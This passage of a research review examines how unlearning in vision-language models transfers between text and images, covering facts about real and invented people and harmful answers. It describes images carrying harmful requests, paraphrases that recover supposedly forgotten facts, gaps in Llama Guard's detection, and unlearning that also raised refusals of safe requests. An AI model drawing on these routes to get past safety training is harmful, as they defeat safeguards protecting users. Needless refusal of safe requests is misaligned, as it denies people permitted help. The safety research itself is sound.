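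Models that can draw have a similar gap. *Modal Aphasia* (2025) found that some could reproduce familiar images, such as film posters, much better than they could describe them. In *Can Visual Generation Expand What Unified Multimodal Models Know?* (2026), models learned a subject's attributes by being trained to draw it, then answered text-only questions about them. They got some right, but often failed to put into words what they could draw correctly.

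### Unlearning depends on how the model learned the fact

Wen and colleagues then tried to make their models unlearn the names using gradient ascent, but it was hard to tune and badly damaged the models. Instead, they trained the models to give a different name for each person and measured how often the models stopped giving the original one. "Unlearning" here means overwriting one name with another, so the old association may still exist in the weights.

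The experiment covered all four combinations of learning and unlearning with descriptions and photographs. When the model unlearned a name in the modality it had learned it in, accuracy fell by about the same proportion in both modalities. When it unlearned the name in the other modality, accuracy fell mostly in the modality used for unlearning. For example, a model that had learned names from photographs and unlearned them with descriptions could still name nearly as many people from photographs as before.

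A model can behave like this without keeping two separate stores. The small foxglove network described earlier can do so with a shared unit. Suppose its three "heart" weights start at 0, and it learns the fact from typed questions only. The shared foxglove unit and the word-only unit are active, so their weights rise to 1, while the weight of the picture-only unit stays at 0. The total is then 2 for a typed question and 1 for a photograph.

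Now suppose unlearning with photographs subtracts 0.5 from the weight of each of the two units that a photograph activates. The shared weight falls to 0.5 and the picture-only weight to –0.5. The typed total drops 25%, to 1.5, and the picture total drops 100%, to 0. The table compares all four combinations with the results from Gemma 3.

| Learned from | Unlearned with | Loss in typed total | Loss in picture total | Result in Gemma 3 |
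|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Text | 50% | 50% | Similar losses in both |
| Text | Pictures | 25% | 100% | Larger loss on photographs |
| Pictures | Pictures | 50% | 50% | Similar losses in both |
| Pictures | Text | 100% | 25% | Larger loss on descriptions |

The small network is invented and its totals are not accuracies, so only its pattern can be compared with Gemma 3's results. The pattern suggests that each fact in Gemma 3 depends partly on weights that both modalities use and partly on weights specific to the modality it was learned in. If so, a developer would want to unlearn a fact in the modality the model learned it from. But a large model has usually been trained on a subject in both, and the developer may not know which mattered more. If the small network learns the fact from both modalities, all three weights are 1, and unlearning through either one lowers the other's total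 by half as much as its own, a transfer ratio of 0.5.

### Unlearning facts about real people and places

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?*, tested facts that models had learned in ordinary training. Their benchmark, UNLINK-VL, has 250 real subjects, including people, landmarks, films and countries. The researchers kept only subjects that models from the Qwen3-VL and Llama 3.2 Vision families recognised by name and from each of two images. They took facts about these subjects from the free database Wikidata and wrote two versions of every question. For example, one version asks where Taylor Swift was born, and the other shows her photograph and asks where the person in it was born.

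They unlearned these facts in two ways. Text unlearning used short passages that named the subject and stated the facts. Image-and-text unlearning used the same passages but replaced the name with a picture. The test pictures were different from those used for unlearning, so the results don't depend on the model forgetting one particular image.

The researchers compared gradient ascent, negative preference optimization (NPO), training to refuse, and direct preference optimization (DPO), which here trains the model to prefer a false statement to the true one. They tested each method by updating all of the model's weights and, separately, by using LoRA, which uses fewer computing resources because it leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small number of added ones.

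#### A worked example

The table shows the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-8B before and after NPO on all its weights. Paraphrases are questions about the same facts in different words. Two-step questions require the model to use a target fact to work out another fact. Retained facts are facts about related subjects that the model should still remember.

| Question | Before | After text unlearning | After image-and-text unlearning |
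|---|---|---|---|
| Typed, target facts | 85.1% | 49.8% | 62.9% |
| Typed, paraphrases | 82.0% | 55.6% | 66.3% |
| Typed, two-step | 69.7% | 53.1% | 57.8% |
| Typed, retained facts | 82.3% | 67.4% | 69.8% |
| Picture, target facts | 82.6% | 71.0% | 45.2% |
| Picture, paraphrases | 79.4% | 69.4% | 53.8% |
| Picture, two-step | 66.9% | 61.8% | 50.7% |
| Picture, retained facts | 80.8% | 68.9% | 66.1% |

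Text unlearning lowered accuracy on typed questions about the target facts from 85.1% to 49.8%, a proportional loss of 35.3 ÷ 85.1 ≈ 0.41. Accuracy on the matching picture questions fell only from 82.6% to 71.0%, a proportional loss of 11.6 ÷ 82.6 ≈ 0.14. The transfer ratio, which is the picture loss divided by the text loss, is 0.14 ÷ 0.41 ≈ 0.34.

Image-and-text unlearning lowered picture accuracy from 82.6% to 45.2%, a relative loss of about 45%, and typed accuracy from 85.1% to 62.9%, a relative loss of about 26%. The typed loss was therefore about 0.58 times the picture loss. Forgetting transferred in both directions, but considerably better from pictures to typed questions than the reverse.

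For example, after text unlearning with NPO, the model replied to the typed Taylor Swift question that it didn't know the exact location. When shown her photograph, it correctly answered "West Reading". A developer who tested only typed questions would have concluded that the fact was gone.

#### Other methods and a larger model

The same asymmetry appears with every method. These are the transfer ratios calculated from the accuracies that Liu, Chen and colleagues report for Qwen3-VL-8B:

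| Method | Text unlearning, all weights | Text unlearning, LoRA | Image-and-text unlearning, all weights | Image-and-text unlearning, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| DPO | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| NPO | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Training to refuse | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.63 |

The 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, tested only with LoRA, gave ratios of 0.20 to 0.34 for text unlearning and 0.60 to 0.64 for image-and-text unlearning. As with the invented names, a larger model didn't share much more between modalities.

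### Damage to neighbouring facts

The ratios don't account for damage to facts the model was supposed to keep. After text unlearning with NPO, Qwen3-VL-8B's picture accuracy fell by 11.6 points on the target facts and by 11.9 points on the retained facts, which covered related subjects. Gradient ascent on all weights was even less selective, lowering picture accuracy by 8.4 points on the target facts and by 17 points on the retained facts.

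One way to correct for this is to subtract the proportional loss on retained facts from the loss on target facts. For text unlearning with NPO, this leaves a loss of about 23% on typed questions and slightly below zero on picture questions, so the ratio is about 0. For image-and-text unlearning, it leaves about 27% on picture questions and 11% on typed ones, a ratio of 0.40. The asymmetry remains, but the corrected text result gives no evidence that unlearning hurt target facts more than retained facts on picture questions.

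This correction may be too strict. Liu, Chen and colleagues chose retained subjects that were related to the targets, so some of the losses on those subjects could come from the same forgetting spreading to similar concepts. Refusal training with LoRA gives a clearer result because it did less damage to related subjects. With the same correction, its ratio is 0.18 for text unlearning and 0.57 for image-and-text unlearning, so some forgetting specific to the targets did transfer from text to pictures, though not much.

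Across the experiments with Qwen3-VL-8B, changing all the weights removed more of the target facts than LoRA did, but lowered scores on retained facts by another 5.3 to 9.1 points. NPO removed the most target facts, and DPO preserved the most retained facts. The LoRA versions usually lost less on ten tests of unrelated abilities than on retained facts. The main exception was gradient ascent, which lowered the score on a science test from 74.3 to about 68.5 with either kind of unlearning. The damage therefore fell mainly on subjects related to the targets. The retained subjects were related in meaning, so the results don't show whether unlearning also damages subjects that merely look like a target, as the simulated damage to fruit concepts suggested it might.

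### What the asymmetry can mean

A model must recognise the subject of a picture before it can recall a fact about it, so it can fail picture questions in a way that it can't fail typed ones. *GraphSeer* (2026), a study of image retrieval, found that Qwen3.5-27B could name the pictured subject in only 35% of the questions in one collection and 47% in another. Liu, Chen and colleagues avoided much of this problem by choosing subjects that the models recognised before unlearning, but the unlearning could have damaged recognition.

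In UNLINK-VL, image-and-text unlearning reduced typed accuracy by 26% on the target facts and 15% on retained facts. If unlearning had broken only recognition, typed accuracy would not have changed, so unlearning must have affected something that typed questions also use. This could be the stored facts, a later step in recalling them, or a tendency to withhold the answer. *AIM* (2026), by contrast, describes an intervention that affected only recognition. A learned change to the image input made LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B refuse most questions about who was pictured, while largely preserving their answers about what was visible. The intervention left the language model unchanged, so its answers to text-only questions could not change.

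Text unlearning gives the clearest evidence against a simple shared store. If typed and picture questions used the same components once the model had identified the subject, unlearning that cut accuracy on typed questions by 41% should have cut accuracy on picture questions by far more than 14%. Much of the damage must have been to something that picture questions don't need. That could be a separate store for text, or only the route from a typed name to the fact. Fully separate stores would fit this result, but they don't explain why image-and-text unlearning affected typed answers about the unlearned subjects so much more than those about retained subjects.

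The asymmetry may arise because the model looks up facts about a typed name in early layers but identifies the subject of a photograph only later. Text unlearning could then change the early layers without affecting answers about photographs, while unlearning with pictures would have to change later layers, which typed questions also pass through. The same reasoning could explain why the invented names carried over better from photographs to descriptions. However, Venhoff and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-VL-7B, from the previous generation of Qwen's models, uses early layers for pictures as well. For the explanation to hold in Qwen3-VL-8B, pictures and names would have to rely on different components within those layers, as Nikankin and colleagues found in other models. Comparing the components before and after unlearning would test this.

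The low transfer from text also seems to conflict with Wen and colleagues' results. Qwen3-VL-8B must have learned many of these facts from text, and Gemma 3 lost names about equally in both modalities after learning and unlearning them from descriptions. One difference is that Qwen3-VL-8B had probably also seen the famous subjects in captioned images. The ratios of 0.34 and 0.58 lie on either side of the 0.5 that the foxglove network gives for a fact learned from both text and images. Another difference is that a description of a person lists features visible in the photograph, while a name has nothing in common with a face, so the model may use more separate routes to get from the name and the face to the fact.

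The same asymmetry does not seem to hold for every kind of unlearning. Experiments on unlearning harmful answers, such as those by Balaji and colleagues, point in the opposite direction.

### Recovering facts with different questions

Unlearning was also incomplete within a single modality, where some of the apparent forgetting applied only to particular wordings. After text unlearning with NPO, Qwen3-VL-8B correctly answered 49.8% of the typed questions about target facts but 55.6% of their paraphrases, even though it had done slightly worse on the paraphrases before unlearning. After image-and-text unlearning, the gap on picture questions was wider, with 45.2% of the original questions and 53.8% of the paraphrases answered correctly.

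Unlearning lowered accuracy less on two-step questions than on direct ones. Text unlearning lowered accuracy on typed questions by 24% for two-step questions and 41% for direct ones. Image-and-text unlearning caused similar losses on picture questions, at 24% and 45%. To take an invented example, a model asked which state contains Taylor Swift's birthplace might use the town without having to name it. But it could also know that she comes from Pennsylvania without remembering the town, so a correct answer to a two-step question is weaker evidence that the target fact survives than a correct paraphrase is.

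These remaining routes affect what a transfer ratio means. If unlearning mainly suppresses answers to one form of question, the model might still answer a picture question because of its different wording as well as its picture. In the example, the text version names Taylor Swift, and the picture version refers to "the person in the image". A useful control would be a text question that identifies the subject without naming her, for instance by describing a singer's career. Low accuracy on both text questions would suggest that the gap comes from the picture rather than the wording.

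### Earlier tests of transfer

Earlier benchmarks had found that forgetting transfers poorly between modalities, but most of them are harder to interpret. *Protecting Privacy in Multimodal Large Language Models with MLLMU-Bench* (2024) reported that unlearning in one modality often left knowledge intact in the other. *OFFSIDE* (2025), which used rumours about 80 footballers, found that removing text-based knowledge failed on rumours that combined text and images, and that models could easily relearn what they had forgotten.

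In *UMU-Bench*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) wrote text-only and image versions of questions about 500 invented and 153 real people. They tried to make LLaVA-1.5-7B forget the facts about 5%, 10% or 15% of the invented people. Unlearning with text worked best on text questions, unlearning with images and text worked best on image questions, and mixing the two improved results on both. Like UNLINK-VL's results, these suggest that unlearning needs to be tested in both modalities. But the model first had to be taught the invented facts, so the results may depend on how it learned them, as they did for Wen and colleagues.

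#### CLEAR

In *CLEAR*, Dontsov, Korzh and colleagues (2024) gave faces to 200 invented authors from an existing text benchmark. They trained a version of LLaVA on the authors' biographies and pictures, then used text, images or both to make it forget 20 of them. Their score combined how closely the model reproduced the right answers with how much probability it gave them. Before unlearning, the model scored 0.35 on the authors it was to forget and 0.51 on the others. A model that had never seen the 20 authors scored 0.19 and 0.51, so a perfect unlearning method should score about the same.

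| Method | Forget and retain scores, text only | Forget and retain scores, images only | Forget and retain scores, both |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.29, 0.51 | 0.24, 0.43 | 0.00, 0.00 |
| DPO | 0.42, 0.45 | 0.23, 0.49 | 0.28, 0.47 |
| Training to answer "I don't know" | 0.39, 0.50 | 0.35, 0.45 | 0.33, 0.46 |
| Gradient ascent with a retain term | 0.00, 0.00 | 0.00, 0.00 | 0.37, 0.51 |

Dontsov and colleagues conclude that unlearning with both modalities works better than unlearning with one, but the results in their table are more mixed. DPO came closest to the ideal when it used only images. NPO with both modalities reduced the forget and retain scores to 0.00, so the model also forgot the authors it was supposed to remember. With only text, DPO and training to answer "I don't know" left the forget score higher than before, so neither produced measurable forgetting on the combined tests.

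Those tests relied on questions about pictures and on captions, and the researchers didn't report a matching text score for each version, so we can't calculate a transfer ratio. *MMUnlearner* (2025) reports that the image generator also didn't always keep an author's appearance consistent, which can make what the model learns from the pictures unstable and the effects of unlearning unpredictable.

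### Changing the language side or the vision side

All the experiments so far varied the input used for unlearning, but researchers can also vary which parts of the model may change. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?*, taught six VLMs the names, faces, fingerprints and personal records of 60 invented people, then made the models forget five of those people. One method, taken from *MMUnlearner*, restricted changes to important weights on the language side, the vision side or both.

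| Qwen3-VL version | Before unlearning | Language side changed | Vision side changed | Both changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | 98.6% | 40.0% | 32.4% | 41.9% |
| 4 billion parameters | 98.6% | 44.8% | 50.5% | 57.6% |
| 8 billion parameters | 98.6% | 14.3% | 19.5% | 21.0% |

The table gives accuracy on direct questions about the forgotten people. Changing the vision side lowered accuracy the most in the smallest model, and changing the language side lowered it the most in the other two. When Sun and colleagues reversed the questions and asked who a record or picture belonged to, the order changed again, and changing the vision side worked best in the largest model. They conclude that no single pathway consistently controls access to a person's identity. The scores combine questions that gave a name with questions that showed a face or fingerprint, so they cannot show how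 much accuracy fell for each modality.

The largest reductions came with lower accuracy on the other 55 people. In the 8-billion-parameter model, accuracy on direct questions about them fell from 100% to between 63% and 65%. The 4-billion-parameter model kept 93.7% of those answers when unlearning changed only its language side. But although unlearning suppressed its direct answers about the forgotten people, it still answered 75.6% of questions that required combining clues to work out who one of them was, slightly more than before.

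An increase in these results doesn't always mean that a model recovered knowledge. When the 2-billion-parameter model was asked whether two observations belonged to the same forgotten person, changing its language side raised its accuracy from 42.5% to 92.5%. But the right answer was always yes, and accuracy also rose sharply for people the model was supposed to remember, so the model may simply have become more inclined to say yes.

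### Unlearning in the language model alone

Some developers might prefer to remove knowledge from the language model alone and then reconnect it to the vision encoder, because this takes less compute and leaves the visual parts unchanged. Liu, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Meta-Unlearning*, tested this with Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B. They trained both models to classify memes as hateful or harmless, or by how harmful they were, and chose groups of memes with similar text as the targets for unlearning. Unlearning lowered the language model's accuracy on the text of those memes, but accuracy often recovered when the full VLM also received the pictures.

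The recovery fits the finding that text unlearning transfers poorly to images, but it is weaker evidence about stored facts. A model can classify a meme as hateful or not without having stored it. The picture may add information missing from the words, which would let the model infer the right label again. By contrast, a photograph of Taylor Swift doesn't show where she was born, so a model that names her birthplace must have stored that fact.

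To make the forgetting last, Liu, Duan and colleagues prepared the language model in repeated rounds before any real unlearning request. In each round, they applied four text-only unlearning steps, reconnected the language model to the unchanged visual parts, and measured what the whole system had forgotten and kept. They then adjusted the language model's starting weights so that the same steps would work better in the next round. After this preparation, a developer would need only text to carry out a real request.

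On the hateful memes, this left accuracy on the targets at 9.8% with text and 20.8% with pictures for Qwen, and at 5.8% and 18.2% for InternVL. Both models kept at least 72% accuracy on the other training memes. NPO applied directly to the full VLMs left picture accuracy on the targets at 64.2% for Qwen and 73.3% for InternVL. But with only two labels, a model that had forgotten a meme could still guess correctly about half the time. Scores near 10% or 20% suggest that the models had learned to give the wrong label, or an answer the marking program couldn't read, rather than to respond as if they had never seen the memes.

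Liu, Duan and colleagues also report that unlearning through the image components gives unstable results. However, the hateful-meme scores for all three methods in that test are identical to the Qwen scores in their main comparison, so it is unclear whether they come from a separate experiment. They acknowledge that their own method, which changes only the language model, may fail when the information is mainly in the vision encoder or the connector.

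## Unlearning harmful answers in one modality and testing in the other

Some developers want a model to stop giving harmful answers on any dangerous subject, rather than just forget particular facts. Researchers test this by training a model on harmful requests in one modality and counting how often it still gives harmful answers in the other. Most have found that text unlearning transfers well to images. But unlearning facts about famous people transferred poorly from text to images, and better from images to text.

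### The claim that text is enough

Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024) argued in *Can Textual Unlearning Solve Cross-Modality Safety Alignment?* that unlearning with text alone may be enough to make a VLM safe with images too. They reasoned that a VLM such as LLaVA turns every image into vectors for its language model, so a language model that has learned not to write harmful text should also be safe when given images. They tested this on two LLaVA models by changing only the language model, using typed requests and the three-part objective that Balaji and colleagues later adopted. The table gives the share of answers that Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, flagged as unsafe before and after unlearning.

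| Model | Typed requests | First image set | Second image set |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 16.2% → 6.0% | 75.7% → 7.5% | 37.5% → 1.8% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 12.2% → 5.9% | 54.9% → 2.1% | 40.7% → 1.6% |

The first image set puts the dangerous part of a request in the picture, and the second combines attacks from eight sources. The share of flagged answers fell below 8% on every test. LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on ordinary picture questions barely changed (68.2% before, 68.5% after), so it had not simply stopped responding to images.

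Chakraborty and colleagues also concluded that adding images to the training data has no benefit. Unlearning with images and text took more than six times as long as text unlearning and left 28.5% and 21.0% of LLaVA-1.5's answers flagged on the two image sets. But the harmful examples for that run came from one small collection of pictures of written requests. When the researchers used a more varied image collection to train the model to refuse, the flagged shares were 7.9% and 6.8%, much closer to the results of text unlearning. They acknowledge that their image data covered fewer harmful subjects than their text data, so the comparison may reflect the breadth of the data more than its modality.

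After text unlearning, the model in one of the paper's examples correctly identified drug equipment in a picture and then declined to help. It could still recognise the objects but had learned to refuse.

### Three designs in both directions

Balaji and colleagues extended this work to three models, LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP and IDEFICS, and also tested transfer from images to text. For text unlearning, they used 1,500 typed harmful requests with answers, then tested the models on 750 other typed requests and 500 images. For image unlearning, they used 1,500 attacks that combine images with text, then tested on 1,000 more of these and on 72 typed questions. The typed questions covered 12 dangerous subjects from the image data, with six wordings for each, from direct to subtle.

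The next table shows the share of answers that Llama Guard flagged. The transfer ratio here is based on the proportional drop in flagged answers instead of the drop in accuracy.

| Unlearned with | Model | Same modality | Other modality | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | LLaVA | 10.7% → 0.0% | 33.8% → 0.4% | 0.99 |
| Text | InstructBLIP | 22.5% → 1.1% | 12.4% → 0.0% | 1.05 |
| Text | IDEFICS | 32.8% → 0.3% | 0.3% → 0.0% | – |
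| Images | LLaVA | 51.1% → 2.4% | 36.1% → 13.9% | 0.65 |
| Images | InstructBLIP | 26.9% → 1.2% | 15.3% → 2.8% | 0.86 |
| Images | IDEFICS | 28.5% → 7.9% | 31.9% → 9.7% | 0.96 |

After text unlearning, Llama Guard flagged under 0.5% of answers to image requests in all three models. This means little for IDEFICS, because only 0.3% of its answers were flagged before unlearning. IDEFICS may not have read or followed the pictured requests well enough to give a harmful answer. It did learn to refuse them, since the share of its answers without a stock refusal phrase fell from 92.6% to zero.

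Image unlearning transferred less completely to text, most clearly in LLaVA. IDEFICS has a ratio near 1 partly because image unlearning was less effective on images. Counting answers that contain no refusal phrases gives ratios of 0.45 for LLaVA, 0.68 for IDEFICS and 0.98 for InstructBLIP instead, so the size of the gap depends on the scoring method.

The results for text are also imprecise, because there were only 72 typed questions. The final rates of 13.9%, 9.7% and 2.8% correspond to ten, seven and two flagged answers. The 95% range is about 8% to 24% for ten out of 72, and about 1% to 10% for two out of 72. The real uncertainty is larger, because six wordings of a question about one subject are not six independent tests.

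Balaji and colleagues attribute the differences between models to their connectors. They think InstructBLIP's 32 query vectors tie images closely to text, while LLaVA's projected image tokens let the language model treat the modalities differently. The explanation is plausible, but the three models also differ in their vision encoders and training, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the connector.

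### Changing one component at a time

To find out which component matters for transfer, Balaji and colleagues repeated image unlearning but let only certain parts of each model change. The table gives the share of flagged answers to image requests, followed by the share for typed questions.

| Part changed | LLaVA | InstructBLIP | IDEFICS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1%, 36.1% | 26.9%, 15.3% | 28.5%, 31.9% |
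| Vision encoder | 45.7%, 36.1% | 17.5%, 16.7% | 23.9%, 31.9% |
| Connector | 36.3%, 36.1% | 38.0%, 27.8% | 6.5%, 31.9% |
| Language model | 1.9%, 16.7% | 0.1%, 2.8% | 10.0%, 1.4% |
| Connector and language model | 2.1%, 11.1% | 42.0%, 31.9% | 4.5%, 18.1% |

When unlearning was applied to only one component, it transferred to text only if that component was the language model. Balaji and colleagues conclude that the language model contains the representations of harmful behaviour. But a typed question doesn't normally pass through the vision encoder or the connector, so changing those parts could not have made answers to typed questions safer, wherever the harmful knowledge is stored. InstructBLIP's answers to typed questions did change slightly, perhaps because it received a placeholder image or because its answers vary at random.

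Changing only the connector in IDEFICS reduced the share of flagged answers to images from 28.5% to 6.5% and left answers to typed prompts exactly as harmful as before. The model could still produce the harmful content, but images led to it less often, so a developer who tested only with images would have thought the unlearning had worked.

The experiment also gives an idea of how much results vary between runs, because Balaji and colleagues report image unlearning in the language model alone twice, with the same training data. In IDEFICS, it left 9.7% of typed answers flagged in the main experiment and 1.4% in this one. The share without a refusal phrase was 31.9% in the main experiment and 4.2% in this one. These differences are as large as some of the differences between designs.

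*On the Role of Vision and Language in Harmful Response Generation* (2026) also studies unlearning component by component, with a forget set better suited to testing with pictures. LLaVA-1.5 wrote short phrases about a category of harm and expanded each into four scenes, which an image generator drew under instructions to leave out visible text. For each picture, LLaVA answered three neutral questions about what was visible, as well as questions about carrying out the harmful activity. A model trained on this data should learn to describe a picture while refusing to help with what it shows, which separates a loss of recognition from a loss of willingness. But the procedure doesn't check whether LLaVA's harmful answers are correct, so the harmful-sounding text being unlearned may contain little real knowledge.

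### Choosing which parts to change

Balaji and colleagues designed their own method, CrossInf, to improve transfer by changing only some parts of the language model. They divide the model into blocks, each consisting of one type of weight in one layer, such as the weights that compute attention queries in layer 15, and estimate how strongly unlearning in each block would affect the other modality.

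For this estimate, the researchers used 100 examples from the forget set and 50 from the other modality. For each example and block, they calculated the gradient, which specifies how training would change the weights, and recorded its size in two numbers. If F contains these numbers for the n forget-set examples and X contains them for the other modality, the influence of the block is

influence = −X C⁻¹ Fᵀ, where C = FᵀF/n + λI

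Here λ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable, and I is the identity matrix. The result has one entry for each pair of examples, and the block's score is the sum of the entries' absolute values. Unlearning then changes only the highest-scoring blocks, which were the top 50% in LLaVA and the top 30% in the other two models. The method never trains on the examples from the other modality, but it needs some of them to rank the blocks.

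The method keeps only the size of each gradient, so it doesn't show whether a typed question and an image would push the weights in the same direction. A block with a high score may therefore matter a lot to both modalities but in different ways.

After image unlearning with CrossInf, the flagged share of typed answers was 1.4% in LLaVA and zero in the other two models. The share without a refusal phrase hardly improved. Compared with ordinary unlearning, it rose from 40.3% to 43.1% in LLaVA and from 3.1% to 5.9% in InstructBLIP, and fell from 31.9% to 27.8% in IDEFICS. Some of LLaVA's answers repeated the question or "I don't know" many times. Such answers are harmless, but they could mean that unlearning had damaged the model's general ability to answer typed questions. The researchers found that LLaVA's accuracy on ordinary picture questions fell only from 75.3% to 74.4%, but they did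 not test harmless typed questions after image unlearning. In IDEFICS, the drop in the flagged share from 9.7% to zero is little more than the difference between the two runs of ordinary unlearning.

### Pictures of words

The 500 images used to test text unlearning were pictures of written requests. Models seem to treat such pictures much like typed requests, as Li and colleagues' study of safety neurons suggested, so refusing them is little evidence of how a model would respond to a photograph of a dangerous object.

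Even among pictures of words, the results depended on the presentation. Balaji and colleagues made another 90 images in 11 styles, with more varied wording, and tested the text-unlearned models on them. Llama Guard flagged 16.3% of LLaVA's answers, 19.2% of InstructBLIP's and 39.4% of IDEFICS's. The shares without a refusal phrase were 69.2%, 57.7% and 64.4%. (Most of these percentages are impossible with 90 images but fit 104, so the set may have been larger than described.)

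Balaji and colleagues interpret this as most of the unlearned behaviour returning. The figures don't establish that, because they are shares of all answers and the researchers don't compare them with the original models' results on the same images. The new images also changed the wording of the requests, so the models might have answered the reworded requests if they had been typed. The experiment does show that a model can succeed on one style of image and still fail many times on others.

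With CrossInf, Llama Guard flagged none of the answers to the varied images. The share of answers without a refusal phrase was 47.1% for LLaVA, 13.5% for InstructBLIP and 3.8% for IDEFICS, but the researchers chose each model's best setting on this same test. With the settings they give for their main comparison, the shares were 62.5%, 63.5% and 22.1%, so InstructBLIP refused less often than it did after ordinary unlearning.

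### Errors in scoring

Three annotators checked a sample of the answers without knowing which model had produced them or whether that model had undergone unlearning. On the 175 answers that all three rated, unlearning reduced the share judged unsafe by about 36 percentage points. Llama Guard missed 49% of the unsafe answers overall and 74% of those produced after unlearning. It often missed answers that gave only part of the harmful information. Counting refusal phrases missed 28% of unsafe answers, and 31% of the answers it flagged as unsafe were harmless.

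If Llama Guard catches only 26% of unsafe answers and raises no false alarms, a flagged share of 0.4% implies a true share of about 1.5%. LLaVA's near-complete transfer from text to the original image set therefore still holds after this correction, and the count of refusal phrases supports it. The same correction would raise the 13.9% for image unlearning to 53%. Only 40.3% of answers lack a refusal phrase, so the miss rate from the whole sample probably doesn't apply to this test. The true share could still be well above 13.9%.

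A result of zero also doesn't rule out unsafe answers. If five of the 72 typed answers were unsafe and Llama Guard had a 74% chance of missing each one, it would miss all five about 22% of the time.

The classifier can also mistake a safe response for a harmful one. Chakraborty and colleagues describe a response that named what was in a picture and then declined to help, which the automatic methods counted as harmful. They added human ratings for this reason, and these also favoured text unlearning. Since unlearning changes how a model words its answers, a classifier's error rate before unlearning may be a poor guide to its error rate afterwards.

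### Behaviour and internal states

After text unlearning, the share of LLaVA's answers to the original image set that contained no refusal phrase fell from 86% to 1%, but its internal states for harmful images seemed to change very little. Balaji and colleagues measured the change with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how a set of inputs relate to one another inside a model before and after training. A score of 1 means the relations are unchanged, and LLaVA scored 0.95. The researchers conclude that unlearning moved a decision boundary near the output that both modalities share, without much changing how the model represents images. In the small foxglove network, raising the threshold for an answer had the same effect.

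However, CKA subtracts the average state before comparing states, so the score would still be 1 if unlearning added the same vector to the state of every harmful image. Research on refusal directions suggests that such a shift can be enough to make a model refuse. A high score is therefore good evidence that the model still distinguishes the images from one another much as before, but the states themselves may have changed a lot.

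The weight changes also suggest that unlearning mainly affected the output. In all three models, both text and image unlearning changed the late layers (24 to 31) most. Basu and colleagues concluded that LLaVA retrieves facts mainly in the first few layers, although later work disputes this for images. If dangerous facts are in the early layers, unlearning may have left many of them in place. Balaji and colleagues accept that their method changes what models tend to say without erasing the underlying knowledge.

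### The same requests as text and as images

The experiments above used different harmful requests for text and for images, which makes the two directions hard to compare. Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *Words Before Pixels* by writing the same unsafe examples in three forms: the original picture with its question, a version with a one-sentence caption in place of the picture, and the picture without the original question. They applied negative preference optimization (NPO) to LLaVA-1.5-7B with 341 examples in one form at a time, then tested it on new requests that all included pictures.

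| Form used for unlearning | Unsafe requests refused or answered irrelevantly | Safe requests refused or answered irrelevantly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.7% | 10.6% |
| Caption and question | 47.6% | 23.5% |
| Picture alone | 35.5% | 21.5% |
| Picture and question | 32.6% | 19.0% |

Text unlearning was the most effective, even though every test request included a picture. But the model still gave a relevant answer to more than half of the unsafe requests, so the transfer was far weaker than in Chakraborty and colleagues' experiments. Text unlearning also affected safe requests. The share refused or answered irrelevantly rose by 18.9 points for unsafe requests and 12.9 points for safe ones, so only 6 points of the rise were specific to unsafe requests. With the original pictures and questions, the share rose less for unsafe requests than for safe ones.

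The picture-alone form isn't a fair test of images because its unwanted answers were descriptions of the pictures, so the model was unlearning how to describe pictures rather than how to help with something harmful. A better comparison pairs the same question with either the caption or the picture, and text has a clear advantage there. Combining forms worked much better than using one. With 1,000 text examples and 500 picture examples, the model refused or answered irrelevantly on 97.5% of unsafe requests, but also on 35.1% of safe ones.

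### Why the favoured direction differs from facts

In UNLINK-VL, the transfer ratio for facts after NPO was 0.34 from text to pictures and 0.58 from pictures to text. For harmful answers in LLaVA, the ratios were higher, at 0.99 from text to pictures and 0.65 from pictures to text. Several differences between the experiments could explain the higher ratios, and some have more support than others.

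How well unlearning transfers between text and images probably depends most on what the model is trained to unlearn. To forget where Taylor Swift was born, a model has to stop answering one question while still answering similar questions about other singers. No general rule separates that question from the others, and the model may retrieve the fact differently from a name than from a face. To stop answering harmful requests, the model can learn a single rule, which is to decline anything that seems dangerous. The work on safety neurons suggests that text training can strengthen a refusal mechanism that images already trigger to some extent. Transfer can then be almost complete even if the model stores dangerous facts separately for each modality.

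Some researchers working on unlearning facts also count a lack of transfer between modalities as success. *Robust MLLM Unlearning via Visual Knowledge Distillation* (2025) proposes disrupting only the model's ability to identify pictured subjects, so that it keeps most of its answers to typed questions. *MMUnlearner* has the same goal.

The training objective also matters, but it can't fully explain the differences in transfer. Chakraborty and colleagues trained their models to refuse, as did Balaji and colleagues, and a refusal makes it easier for one response to cover both modalities. Yao and colleagues used NPO without a refusal target and found much weaker transfer. However, in UNLINK-VL, training to refuse gave nearly the same ratios as NPO. Refusal training seems to transfer well mainly when the refusals cover a broad kind of request that the model can recognise in both modalities.

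The experiments on harmful memes by Liu, Duan and colleagues provide some support for this. Text unlearning often failed once the model saw the picture. The task was to classify the memes, so a general tendency to refuse dangerous requests would not have been enough.

The test images also differed. UNLINK-VL used new photographs, which the model had to recognise, while Balaji and colleagues used pictures of words, which it only had to read. Using pictures of words probably made the transfer from text look more complete. It can't explain all of Chakraborty and colleagues' results, because their image sets included other kinds of pictures. But in one example they give, the typed part of the request already showed harmful intent, so the model could have refused without understanding the picture.

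Balaji and colleagues' tests also differed in difficulty. The typed questions came in six wordings, some subtle, while the images in the main test had a single style. On the more varied images, text unlearning left 16.3%, 19.2% and 39.4% of answers flagged in LLaVA, InstructBLIP and IDEFICS, respectively. Image unlearning left 13.9%, 2.8% and 9.7% of answers to typed questions flagged in the same models. By these figures, unlearning transferred better from images to text than from text to images, as it did for facts. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different questions and the rates before unlearning are missing for the varied images, but it is still a strong reason to doubt that the asymmetry in the main experiment is a general property of VLMs.

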